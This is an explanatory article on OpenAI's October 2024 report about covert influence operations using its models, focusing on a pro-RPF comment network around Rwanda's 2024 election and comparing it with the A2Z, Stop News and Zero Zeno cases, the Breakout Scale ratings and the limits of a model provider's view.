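# OpenAI's October 2024 report on influence operations and the Rwandan election comments

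## What OpenAI published in October 2024 and how it investigated

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) is a 54-page report on people who used the company's AI models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, to deceive the public or prepare cyberattacks. OpenAI released it on 9 October 2024 with a short announcement, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's principal investigator, and Michael Flossman, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote the report. Most of its cases are influence operations or closely related activity. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want.

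OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of 2024, and the report presents eleven cases as a sample. Its main finding is that operators kept experimenting with the models, but OpenAI saw no evidence that this had helped any of them build a viral audience or write substantially new malware. The case that spread most widely was a hoax about AI. On 18 June 2024 an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credit, and posts about it drew thousands of retweets. OpenAI's models had not produced the message, which someone appears to have typed by hand.

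The finding covers only the operations that OpenAI caught. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, had warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into the company's previous report, from May 2024, because nobody knew which operations were still undiscovered.

| Case | Origin | Target | How OpenAI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | China (suspected) | OpenAI staff, governments | Outside tip |
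| CyberAv3ngers | Iran (suspected) | Industrial control systems | Outside tip |
| STORM-0817 | Iran | Android phones, Instagram and LinkedIn profiles | Outside tip |
| Russian "troll" hoax | United States (likely) | Users of X | Public reporting |
| Stop News | Russia | West Africa, UK | Meta's threat report |
| A2Z | United States | Readers in 11 languages, mostly on Azerbaijan | Internal investigation |
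| STORM-2035 | Iran | US voters, among others | Public reporting |
| Bet Bot | Not stated; access through an Israeli startup | Sports fans on X | Internal investigation |
| Rwandan election content | Rwanda | Rwanda's election | Clemson University research |
| Corrupt Comment | Not stated | Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation | Internal investigation |
| Tort Report | Not stated; mainly in Vietnamese | Independent Vietnamese media | Internal investigation |

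In the three cyber cases (SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817), hackers used the models for research, scripting and debugging. OpenAI judged that they gained little beyond what public tools already offered.

Seven of the eleven leads came from outside the company, so the sample partly reflects where other investigators were looking and is a poor guide to how common such operations were.

OpenAI later put the case studies on separate web pages, which can mislead anyone who cites them. The pages for *Rwandan election content* (2024) and *Corrupt Comment* (2024) are dated 1 October 2024, eight days before the report came out. The Rwandan page also breaks off in the middle of a sentence about hashtags and omits the rest of the impact assessment, which the PDF includes in full.

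### What a model provider can see

As a model provider, OpenAI can see the requests its users make and the completions, which are the texts or images a model returns. This gives it a view of the middle of an operation. Before operators turn to a model, they have usually acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts from companies that OpenAI calls "upstream" providers. They later publish on "downstream" platforms such as X and Facebook. In between, OpenAI saw people drafting comments, inventing biographies for fake accounts and debugging code.

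OpenAI's position sometimes lets it see things a platform would miss. The accounts in Corrupt Comment replied on X to members of the foundation set up by the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. These looked like ordinary replies on X, but OpenAI saw no sign that the operators had given its models the original posts to read. The operators had generated general criticism of the foundation and then posted it under whatever its members wrote.

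Prompts can also help identify the people who wrote them. In a later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI judged that one set of accounts probably originated in China, partly because the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were active during office hours in mainland China. The October 2024 report gives little evidence of this kind. For instance, OpenAI wrote that it had linked the activity of the Rwandan accounts to individuals in Rwanda, but it did not name them or explain how it made the link.

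A single request often proves very little, because someone who asks for a translation or help with a website may be doing honest work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI placed a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone".

OpenAI also cannot see what happens to a text after the model returns it, unless the text appears in public. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the blog post that accompanied its May report, acknowledged that OpenAI does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. This limited what OpenAI could establish in two of the October cases. Bet Bot was a spam network that steered sports fans towards gambling sites, and many of its completions looked like direct messages on X. Because direct messages are private, OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent them, though some prompts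 suggested real conversations. It also had no figures for how many people clicked on the links. The people behind Tort Report generated complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese outlets, apparently to get Facebook and YouTube to remove the posts. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had filed the complaints and could only check that the posts were still online.

OpenAI also could not directly measure the size of an audience. It relied on public follower counts and engagement (countable reactions to a post, such as likes, replies and shares), which do not show who read a post without reacting.

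### From a lead to a ban

The steps of OpenAI's investigation are easiest to follow in the STORM-2035 case. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed website domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. Using that lead, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts generating articles, typically of 700 to 900 words, that appeared on five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative.

Without an outside lead, OpenAI had to rely on its own detection. At a press briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), Nimmo said that new AI tools had cut some analytical steps from days to minutes, and that the company had found some recent operations because it used AI. The report says that investigations still need intensive human judgment throughout. It does not explain what the tools look for.

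The investigators then searched for the completions online, combining the company's private records with open-source research, which uses only publicly visible material. For STORM-2035, they matched short comments to more than a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. One user had asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's, but OpenAI never found the resulting article online. The accounts also posted some material that did not come from OpenAI. Its staff ran some of the accounts' beauty images through a classifier for DALL·E 3, the company's image generator, and the result was negative.

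The report reproduces screenshots of public posts but not the logs behind them, and OpenAI did not say how close the wording had to be to count as a match. Readers can confirm that a post existed but have to trust OpenAI that one of its models wrote it.

OpenAI then banned the accounts and shared its findings. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full May report, describes the routine: the company bans the accounts, sends threat indicators to other firms and passes what it has learned to its own safety teams. A threat indicator is a trace, such as a web domain, that helps others find the same operators. After OpenAI shared its findings on STORM-2035, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an earlier Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two before. In the Rwandan case, new accounts generated similar content after the ban,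 and OpenAI banned those as well.

### How OpenAI wrote up and rated each case

The case studies follow a set order, which OpenAI adapted from a framework it credits to the network analysis firm Graphika. The original framework has three parts: actor, behavior and content. "Actor" covers who was behind the activity, as far as OpenAI could tell, and "behavior" covers what they did and through which accounts. OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", except in the Stop News case, and closed with a section on impact.

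The change of word matters when reading the cases because the content the public saw can differ from the completions the model produced. For example, the model did not produce the viral post in the hoax case.

All eight non-cyber cases end with a rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Nimmo devised the scale himself, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in 2020. The rating depends on how many platforms carry the operation's material and how many communities see it. A community here means like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The definitions below combine Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* with Nimmo's later essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), a collection by Smith,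 Bateman and Jackson.

- Category 1: the operation stays on one platform and in one community. A network of bots that retweet each other, and that no one else retweets, belongs here.
- Category 2: the operation either appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or stays on one platform and reaches several communities there.
- Category 3: it is on several platforms and reaches several communities on each.
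- Category 4: it leaves social media, and mainstream outlets report its material uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets by Russian trolls in an article about Starbucks.
- Category 5: celebrities, politicians or other people with a large following amplify it. Jeremy Corbyn, as leader of the UK opposition, did this before a general election when he unveiled leaked documents that a Russian operation had planted online.
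- Category 6: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action. The 2020 version also counts calls for violence, and the later essay counts a credible risk of a real-world effect.

An operation can fall into Category 2 for two quite different reasons. Nimmo's multi-platform example is Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically got no reaction from real users. His single-platform example is a 2019 campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency that stayed on Instagram but got its memes to supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun rights and other causes. OpenAI has given the rating for both reasons. It gave STORM-2035 a 2 for activity on several platforms with no sign that real people had picked it up. It gave the Rwandan network a tentative 2 for activity on X alone, because the network's hashtags had sometimes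 entered the national trends.

Nimmo chose the term "potential impact" for what the scale measures. An operation can affect people only if they see its material, so reaching no one is evidence that it failed, but reaching an audience does not show that it changed any minds. He designed the scale for investigators who have to compare operations while evidence is still coming in, and he expected ratings to change. Ratings can also jump from one post to the next. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, was mostly in Category 2, but it briefly reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

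None of the operations in the October 2024 report reached Category 5. Two years later, OpenAI put a Russian operation in Latin America in that category, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### The networks with election content

OpenAI counted four networks in 2024 that had produced at least some election material and placed all four in Category 2. They were the Rwandan accounts, STORM-2035 on the US presidential race, A2Z on the European Parliament elections, and the Israeli operation Zero Zeno on India. Zero Zeno is not among the eleven cases because OpenAI had already described it in May.

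OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) traces that network to STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel. "Zeno" refers to the founder of Stoic philosophy, and "Zero" to the engagement the network attracted. Most of the network's activity concerned the Gaza conflict and relations between Jews and Muslims, and targeted audiences in Canada, the United States and Israel. In early May 2024 it also began posting English comments that criticized India's ruling party, the BJP, and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI stopped this activity in less than 24 hours.

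Some of the engagement on Zero Zeno's posts was fake engagement, meaning likes, comments or followers that an operation produces or buys for itself. Its accounts replied to one another with generated comments, sometimes under the same profile picture. Other comments were unrelated to the posts they appeared under, such as one about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. OpenAI found little if any reaction from real people, but it noted that Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts, so the counts it could still see may have been incomplete.

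OpenAI disrupted an operation around Ghana's presidential election in November 2024, after the October report came out, and first described it in February 2025, though people sometimes group that operation with these four.

Of the four networks, only the Rwandan one dealt exclusively with an election. Elections were a minor part of the other three networks' activity. STORM-2035 also covered Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence, A2Z mostly praised Azerbaijan, and Zero Zeno's work on India had barely started.

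## What Clemson University and OpenAI each found in Rwanda

Rwandans voted for a president and a parliament on 15 July 2024. President Paul Kagame won 99.18 percent of the vote, according to final results carried by the news site allAfrica. CNBC Africa's *Rwanda President Kagame reelected with 99.18% of votes* gives the electoral commission's turnout figure as 98.20 percent. Kagame's party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), has governed since it drove out the forces responsible for the 1994 genocide.

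The commission approved only two challengers and barred several other candidates, according to International IDEA's *Incumbent Kagame wins presidential election with 99 per cent of vote* (2024). The barred candidates included Victoire Ingabire, a long-time critic of Kagame, and the businesswoman Diane Rwigara, according to The Irish Times' *Rwanda's president Paul Kagame secures election victory with 99% of vote* (2024).

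On 28 May, seven weeks before the vote, news outlets began publishing "Rwanda Classified", an investigation into how the government treats its critics. Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based journalism network, coordinated 50 journalists from 17 outlets in 11 countries. They examined the death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali in a suspicious car crash. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* also describes the unacknowledged presence of Rwandan soldiers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *In the West and online, Rwanda's influence machine keeps churning* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) describes lobbyists working for Rwanda abroad, as well as online attacks on exiles and foreign writers. Some of those attacks took place in 2021 and 2022, so organized trolling of the government's critics began before ChatGPT was released.

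### The network Clemson found

The investigation drew many hostile posts on X, and researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina started looking at who was writing them. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 20 June 2024) described a coordinated network of at least 464 accounts that had posted more than 650,000 messages since January, an average of about 1,400 per account, or roughly eight a day for an account active the whole time.

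The study is open-source research, so the researchers had to infer coordination from public behavior. According to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024), they relied on posting patterns and the coordinated use of hashtags. Most messages went out during normal working hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggested that people were posting them as part of their jobs. Morgan Wack, the lead author, later told Hervada (2025) in an interview in *Rwanda Classified* that the posts almost always consisted of one or two sentences followed by a hashtag. Any of these habits could be innocent in a single account, since party supporters share slogans and many people use X at work, so the case for coordination depends on the habits appearing together across hundreds of accounts.

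The evidence of AI use came from accounts that mistakenly posted their instructions to ChatGPT, or the opening of its reply, along with the propaganda. One post offered "50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", the party's name for itself, each ending in the hashtag #ThanksPK. Someone had evidently asked for a list and forgotten to delete its introductory line.

A slip like this proves that ChatGPT wrote that particular text, but not how many of the 650,000 messages came from a model. In an article on allAfrica (2024), Wack called ChatGPT one of the tools the network used. VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) treated all 650,000 messages as AI-made, which Wack's article does not support.

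Most of the network's output was not about the election. According to the study, as reported by VOA, 52 percent of the content concerned the conflict in eastern Congo, 16 percent attacked Kagame's critics, and the rest, about a third, praised his achievements. UN experts say Rwandan troops have backed the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, while Rwanda accuses the Congolese government of supporting the FDLR, a militia founded by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. The network promoted Rwanda's position. The hashtag #DisarmFDLR appeared in over 145,000 posts, more than a fifth of the total, and seven of the twenty most common hashtags targeted the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi.

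The accounts attacked critics and tried to distract from criticism. One image put Ingabire's face on a militia fighter carrying a machine gun. Other posts filled discussions of Rwanda's conduct with cheerful material about the football clubs the country sponsors, such as Arsenal and Bayern Munich. In the days after "Rwanda Classified" came out, the 464 accounts produced 44 percent of all tweets containing #RwandaClassified, according to Hervada.

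In the weeks before the vote, several of the network's accounts began promoting election hashtags such as #ToraKagame2024 ("tora" means "vote"). Wack thought the result was a foregone conclusion and expected the posts to serve instead as evidence of the president's popularity and the election's legitimacy.

### What OpenAI saw from inside

OpenAI followed up on the Clemson study and banned a set of ChatGPT accounts in early July, about two weeks after the study appeared and shortly before polling day. It had found users generating batches of short comments, most of them about how the RPF had benefited the country. The comments usually carried two or three main hashtags: #RPFOnTop, #PKNiWowe (roughly "PK, it's you", after Kagame's initials) and #ToraKagame24.

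OpenAI traced the comments to a range of accounts on X, some of which posted hundreds of tweets an hour. An account posting 200 tweets an hour posts one every 18 seconds, a rate that is easy to keep up with a prepared list but very hard for someone composing each comment. OpenAI did not say whether the operators posted by hand or used software.

Most of the comments were in English, though the network also produced many in French and Kinyarwanda. More than 70 percent of the population speaks only Kinyarwanda, according to Freedom House's *Rwanda*, so English was an odd choice for a campaign aimed at Rwandan voters. It makes more sense if the operators also wanted to impress readers abroad. Africa Confidential reported that the wider network's target audience included neighboring countries and Europe. But the operators may have just found English easier, and OpenAI did not say whom it thought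 they were trying to reach.

### "Theme and variations"

Earlier networks of this kind in Africa mostly pasted the same text into many accounts, a practice researchers call "copy-pasta". Platforms can catch this by searching for identical posts. Operators can avoid that detection by using a language model, which can reword one message as often as needed in a few seconds.

OpenAI described the Rwandan comments as "theme and variations" and argued that this method has a weakness. A short text on a narrow theme can only use so many synonyms and sentence structures, so the versions start to look related as their number grows.

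Suppose the theme is that the party brought clean water to villages. Three invented comments might read:

- "Thanks to the RPF, our village has clean water."
- "Our village has safe water, thanks to the RPF."
- "The RPF gave our community clean water."

A filter for identical posts would miss all three comments, but each has the same three parts: credit to the party, the benefit, and the place that received it. If there were four ways to phrase each part, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Two comments picked at random would share at least one phrase 58 percent of the time, and any 65 comments would include at least one exact repeat. A real model has far more than four options for each part and can also change the word order, so the resemblance shows only in a larger batch, such as these thousands of comments on a handful of themes.

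Wack, working outside OpenAI, made the same observation, telling Hervada that "there aren't 1,000 ways of wording a single idea". Similar wording is better evidence of coordination than of AI, because party volunteers working from a shared sheet of talking points would also produce near-duplicates. The evidence linking the Rwandan comments to ChatGPT was text that operators had pasted by mistake and, later, OpenAI's own records.

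### Few reactions, but trending hashtags

OpenAI estimated that the network produced at least thousands of tweets. No post it found reached double digits in replies, likes or shares, and many had none. OpenAI considered this combination of high volume and low engagement typical of comment spam.

OpenAI thought the operators may also have been repeating hashtags to make them trend, which would put their posts in front of people who did not follow the accounts. During its investigation, OpenAI saw some of the network's hashtags among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. This is a form of hashtag flooding, which means posting a hashtag in bulk to make it trend or to crowd out other posts. Investigators had reported attempts to make hashtags trend without generative AI as early as 2017.

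It could not establish that the network made them trend. The RPF's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, was also repeatedly posting #ToraKagame24. In the last weeks of a campaign, a ruling party's slogan might well trend without help from fake supporters.

An investigator trying to separate the two effects would need to know what share of the posts using a tag came from the network in the hours before it trended, and whether the tag would have trended without them. OpenAI published no such share and concluded that open-source research could not settle the question. The 44 percent that Clemson calculated for #RwandaClassified is the closest available figure, but it is little help in judging the campaign tags, because Clemson was studying a wave of posts against a news investigation, whereas the ruling party itself was promoting #ToraKagame24. The network's tentative Category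 2 rating on the Breakout Scale therefore depends on trends the network may not have caused.

### How far the two accounts agree

Hervada wrote that OpenAI had corroborated the Clemson study, and on the central point it did. Clemson had inferred from public posts that people were using ChatGPT to write pro-RPF messages for X, and OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts of people doing so. But OpenAI did not say how many of Clemson's 464 accounts had posted the comments, and it did not mention Congo in its case study.

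The totals are hard to compare because they measure different things. Clemson counted everything that a set of X accounts had posted since January, whether a person or a model had written it. OpenAI started from ChatGPT accounts and looked for their output online. The small fraction produced by dividing OpenAI's thousands by Clemson's 650,000 is meaningless because OpenAI gave a minimum, its figure leaves out text from other companies' models, and the two sets of X accounts may only partly overlap.

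For the same reason, the finding about single-digit engagement applies only to the comments OpenAI traced, which were about the election. Some of the hundreds of thousands of posts about Congo may have drawn more or less engagement.

OpenAI described the network as purely about the election. That fits the ChatGPT accounts but not the X network Clemson had mapped, where the election was a late addition. The operators may have divided up the work. Africa Confidential reported that in one campaign different posters had the job of attacking the Burundian army over its alleged cooperation with the FDLR, so others could have been assigned the election. Or the accounts may have moved on to campaign material by the time OpenAI began investigating. Neither investigation provides enough detail to choose between these explanations.

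A smaller difference concerns copying. Wack wrote that the network rarely copied text word for word, while OpenAI saw occasions when many accounts posted the same tweet. These observations are compatible because, according to Hervada, the Clemson team also found dozens of identical posts that different accounts published almost simultaneously, a tiny share of the 650,000 posts.

### Who was behind it

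Neither investigation showed that the Rwandan state ran the network. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub calls the campaign "RPF-aligned", meaning its posts served the RPF's interests. OpenAI did not mention an employer or government office for the individuals it linked to the ChatGPT accounts. VOA, by contrast, wrote that Kagame's government had launched the campaign.

The working-hours pattern fits a government operation, but also a contractor or a group of loyal employees with spare time. Freedom House described an arrangement between state direction and spontaneous support. The government has mobilized graduates of Itorero, a state-run civic school, to argue online against people it regards as enemies of the state. Local sources said that members of this "Twitter Army" could earn jobs in government institutions or in companies with ties to the ruling party. People recruited this way could have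 produced much of what Clemson and OpenAI saw, though Freedom House did not connect the 464 accounts to the scheme.

The Rwandan government does not appear to have responded publicly to the Clemson study or to OpenAI's report. It did respond to the "Rwanda Classified" series. In a statement of 28 May 2024, carried by allAfrica, the government spokesperson's office dismissed the series as a politically motivated campaign meant to disrupt the July elections. The office said it had declined to engage with "re-hashed accusations" that it had already addressed. The statement came out more than three weeks before the Clemson study, so it does not address the evidence about ChatGPT.

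### The network after the bans

OpenAI could close ChatGPT accounts but not the accounts on X. Nearly all the accounts Clemson had identified were still active in early July 2024, when Africa Confidential reported on them, and some were still posting in 2025.

In late January 2025, M23 rebels and Rwandan troops captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo. Thirteen South African soldiers serving with a regional force died in Congo that month, and relations between Kagame and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, soured. On 3 February one of the accounts from the Clemson study called on Ramaphosa to resign. Hervada found that the account had made three of the post's four images with Grok, the AI system built into X. The three images showed Ramaphosa and Tshisekedi perched above piles of minerals. Other accounts posted one of the images at least five times in four days. Wack recognized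 the technique because the network had often spread AI-generated images across its accounts very quickly.

Two days later another account from the study posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes calling for sanctions on Congo. Its profile picture was an altered photograph of an Algerian actress. Forbidden Stories also found posts with the same hashtag, #SanctionDRC, that began with a stray number, as if someone had copied them from a numbered list. Similar carelessness had exposed the network in 2024. The stray numbers suggest that a model wrote the text, but they do not identify the model. There is less doubt about which system made the images, and OpenAI would have had no record of them because the request went to another company's system.

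Later activity is less clearly linked to the original network. In March 2025, when Rwanda broke off diplomatic relations with Belgium, coordinated accounts on X harassed Belgian officials. The next edition of Freedom House's *Rwanda* described the accounts' methods as similar to those of the election network but did not establish that the same accounts or people were involved.

In 2026, The Elephant, an online magazine, examined attacks on Samuel Baker Byansi, an exiled journalist who had contributed to "Rwanda Classified". It analyzed more than 1,000 posts from January 2022 to May 2026 and reported signs of AI in most of the English text. It also found over 100 accounts that replied whenever Byansi posted about Kagame. The magazine did not explain what it counted as a sign of AI, and part of its sample predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also did not match any of these accounts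 to Clemson's 464 accounts.

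## The Azerbaijan, Stop News and Ghana operations and later checks on them

The X accounts that had praised Rwanda's ruling party kept posting after OpenAI banned their operators from ChatGPT in July 2024. By contrast, OpenAI banned a network it named A2Z in early June, and the social media accounts it had identified as part of that network stopped posting. They stayed inactive through the European Parliament elections and the British and French elections that followed, and some resumed posting in late August.

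### A2Z and its reliance on one provider

OpenAI said A2Z's operators were in the United States, though they wrote mostly about Azerbaijan and its neighbors. The name refers to Azerbaijan and to the operators' use of AI at nearly every stage of their work. They used OpenAI's API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024), the models wrote biographies for fake personas, analyzed other people's posts and comments, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. The operators then posted the replies on X or Facebook.

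This let the fake accounts take part in conversations, which the Rwandan network could not do with its batches of slogans. In one Turkish thread, someone claimed that all Zionists in Turkey were followers of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. An A2Z account replied that such generalizations were dangerous. When a second person joined in, the account insisted that Atatürk had wanted peace. An Italian exchange went less smoothly. Two people were arguing about NATO, and one listed Azerbaijan among the countries where things were going badly. The A2Z account defended NATO and then added "let's collaborate with Azerbaijan for energy security".

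Praise for Azerbaijan's government was the most common theme, and some comments answered criticism of its human rights record. The accounts also promoted the United Arab Emirates as a safe place to invest, and some discussed cryptocurrencies or the benefits of AI. In France, they attacked President Emmanuel Macron and supported the far-right National Rally. In American politics, one account posed as a liberal critic of Donald Trump, while another urged people to support him "more than ever". OpenAI thought the range of topics might mean the operation was commercial. A firm with several clients would explain the range, but OpenAI did not name a firm or a client.

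OpenAI matched about 150 accounts to the network and thought there were probably hundreds. Some had paid for X's blue check mark. The most popular account it found on X had 222 followers, and more typical ones had between about 15 and the low twenties. Posts on X usually drew single-digit engagement. On Facebook, the most popular post got 36 reactions, and most got five or fewer.

At 20 followers each, 150 accounts would have about 3,000 followers in total, or fewer if some people followed more than one. Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people saw the comments, because A2Z mostly replied to other people. One of its accounts commented under a Bloomberg report, where Bloomberg's readers could see it. The replies A2Z received are better evidence that it reached someone. OpenAI found several from real people, some of whom contradicted the fake accounts. It put the operation at the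 top end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, with a risk of reaching Category 3.

OpenAI concluded that AI had made the operation easier to run but also easier to disrupt. Before generative AI, running so many accounts in so many languages would probably have taken a large team of trolls, who would have cost money and might have leaked. The models removed much of the need for such a team. But an operation that relies on one provider to create its personas, read its targets' posts and write its replies can lose all three abilities at once, while a troll farm that loses one writer still has the others.

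The silence after the ban is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. The operators may have stopped because a client's contract ended, or because they realized that investigators had found them, since OpenAI also shared what it knew with other companies. The survival of the Rwandan accounts supports the argument somewhat, because their operators seem to have used ChatGPT mainly to write short comments. However, the two networks differed in many other ways, including who ran them.

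The dependence was also temporary. When some A2Z accounts resumed posting in late August, a small number of their posts showed signs of AI generation, but OpenAI's models had not produced that text. The operators may have used another model for those posts and may have written the rest themselves. Losing OpenAI's models had stopped their posting for about eleven weeks, a period that included three elections.

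Outside investigators have had little evidence to examine in this case, because OpenAI published screenshots of some posts but no list of the accounts. It did publish the domains of four Stop News websites, which made that operation much easier to check.

### Stop News: fake newspapers and real advertisements

Meta's investigators found Stop News before OpenAI did. *Second Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024) described a Russian network from which Meta had removed 20 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and nine Instagram accounts. Its main assets were websites posing as news outlets. One, Euro Top News, claimed to be based in the UK, but it gave *OK!* magazine's address as its own and used the tax number of an unrelated British marketing firm.

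The sites published many stories that resembled articles from Fox News, Deutsche Welle, the *Telegraph* and others. Meta's investigators judged that the operators had probably used AI to summarize the originals so that the copies would look more distinctive. Between political stories, the sites ran celebrity gossip and wikiHow articles, probably to attract readers and rank higher in search results.

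OpenAI followed this lead to a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) explains that the users were generating articles for the fake outlets, short comments for X and images for both. The name comes from "newstop", a brand that two of the sites used. Their output depended on the language:

- In English, they mostly covered British news, sport and culture. One site seems to have carried nothing else, while another mixed in criticism of Ukraine and of British support for it.
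- In French, they wrote about music and culture, especially in West Africa, and attacked France and Ukraine. Some comments accused France of botching the Paris Olympics.
- In Russian, they advertised businesses around St Petersburg. They wrote a welcome page for a renovation company's website, as well as "official" replies to customer reviews.

The Russian advertising was the main clue to who the operators were. A government troll farm would have little reason to answer a renovation company's customers, but a marketing agency might do that and also write about Ukraine. OpenAI judged the activity consistent with a marketing company and saw no sign that the advertised businesses knew about the political work.

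The operators used DALL·E images unusually often. They favored cartoons with bright colors or a dramatic tone, and OpenAI saw no sign that they meant to pass any off as pictures of real events. The images were probably meant to attract attention, but they got little engagement. For profile pictures, the operators mostly used fake faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of AI whose output anyone can download.

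Most of the X accounts had double-digit follower counts. OpenAI cited a total following of 2,100 on Meta's platforms. It added Meta's figures of about 300 accounts following the Pages and 1,800 following the Instagram accounts, so anyone who followed both would be counted twice. The operators had spent about $2,800 on advertising on Meta's platforms.

### The partnerships that were probably never agreed

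These numbers would normally have put Stop News in Category 2. OpenAI rated it Category 3 because it found that a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California all appeared to have announced "information partnerships" with the UK-focused outlets on their own websites. The announcements typically said that the outlet would give the organization publicity and, in return, be able to engage with its members, for example through joint publications.

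If the announcements were real, people in several unconnected communities had agreed to partner with the operation, which would justify the higher rating. OpenAI said it did not know how the partnerships had come about, what the operators wanted from them, or whether the outlets had kept in touch with their partners. It did not report asking the school, the church or the association about them.

In *Operation "Stop News"* (October 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that open-source researchers and VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had shown the partnerships were "likely fictional". The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organizations' websites to add the text without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered its rating of the operation to Category 2.

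OpenAI read the announcements correctly but misidentified who had posted them. It took a page on a church's website to be a statement by the church, which is usually a safe assumption. The correction suggests that the operation was less successful at winning people over but used more intrusive methods, since the operators were tampering with the websites of unrelated organizations.

### Who was behind Stop News

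VIGINUM's findings come from a joint report with the UK Foreign Office and the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published on 12 June 2025 according to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025). The report is mainly about African Initiative, a Moscow-based news agency that operates openly in Africa. VIGINUM calls the covert operation associated with the agency "AI-Freak". Hervé Letoqueux, VIGINUM's head of operations, also used that name for a conference talk, *AI-Freak* (2025).

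AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that VIGINUM thought Moscow had probably directed the campaign and that a web marketing company subcontracted by African Initiative had probably run it. This agrees with OpenAI's guess about a marketing company and adds African Initiative as the client. OpenAI's own evidence supports only the part about the company. When OpenAI wrote about Stop News again in October 2025, it cited VIGINUM on the partnerships but did not mention African Initiative.

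African Initiative was founded in September 2023, a month after Yevgeny Prigozhin died in a plane crash. Prigozhin had led the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force that also promoted Russian interests in Africa, and Moscow was moving quickly to replace the group's operations there. Euronews (2025), citing VIGINUM's findings, reported that some of the people who run African Initiative have ties to Russian intelligence and that others used to belong to Wagner. Those ties make state direction more plausible, but they do not show who gave the marketing company its instructions.

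There is less reason to believe that Nigeria was a hub or main audience for the operation. Ojeme, in *Nigeria targeted in digital Russian influence campaign, says French intelligence report*, wrote that the joint report linked the Newstop Africa site to AI-Freak and treated a phone number with Nigeria's dialing code as a sign that the country might be either. The same operators had already borrowed a London magazine's address, so a phone number on one of their sites is weak evidence of where they worked. Nigeria would also be an odd main audience for the French-language articles and comments that OpenAI saw, because its official language is English.

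The investigators agree more closely on how the operation worked. AFP reported that VIGINUM had found thousands of articles, most of them non-political, which matches the filler that Meta and OpenAI described. VIGINUM also found that the use of AI-generated images "has fallen drastically" since the Meta and OpenAI reports. OpenAI saw the same decline in requests to its own models. VIGINUM was looking at published material, so the operators had not moved all their image-making to another company.

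### The return with AI newsreaders

Franklin and colleagues predicted in 2024 that Russian operations built around websites would continue for as long as their customers wanted them, whether or not they worked. Stop News continued into 2025, when OpenAI banned another set of accounts that were producing material for the same fake outlets, along with advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

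By then the operators were putting more effort into video. They typically gave ChatGPT a long text in Russian and asked for a video script, then a French translation of the script, and finally hashtags and a description that would rank well in searches. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each one, apparently to feed into another company's video generator.

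The videos appeared on YouTube and TikTok, many with an AI-generated newsreader between clips of events in Africa. OpenAI could not tell which service had made the newsreader. Meta's investigators had already seen AI newsreaders on the operation's YouTube channels in 2024, criticizing President Joe Biden for sending aid to Ukraine. OpenAI added an account of how the operators prepared the scripts.

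One mistake also showed where they had worked without ChatGPT's help. A caption in a video praising Russia's Africa Corps used the French word "ces" (these) instead of "ses" (its). The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had the right one, so probably someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody with good French had checked it.

The figures below, from OpenAI, cover the YouTube and TikTok channels that used the newsreader.

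| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | About 1,900 | About 1,900 |
| Videos | 56 | 50 |
| Total views | Not published | About 255,000 |
| Most-viewed video | 63,300 | 37,000 |
| Least-viewed video | 87 | 126 |
| Likes | 5,855 | Not published |

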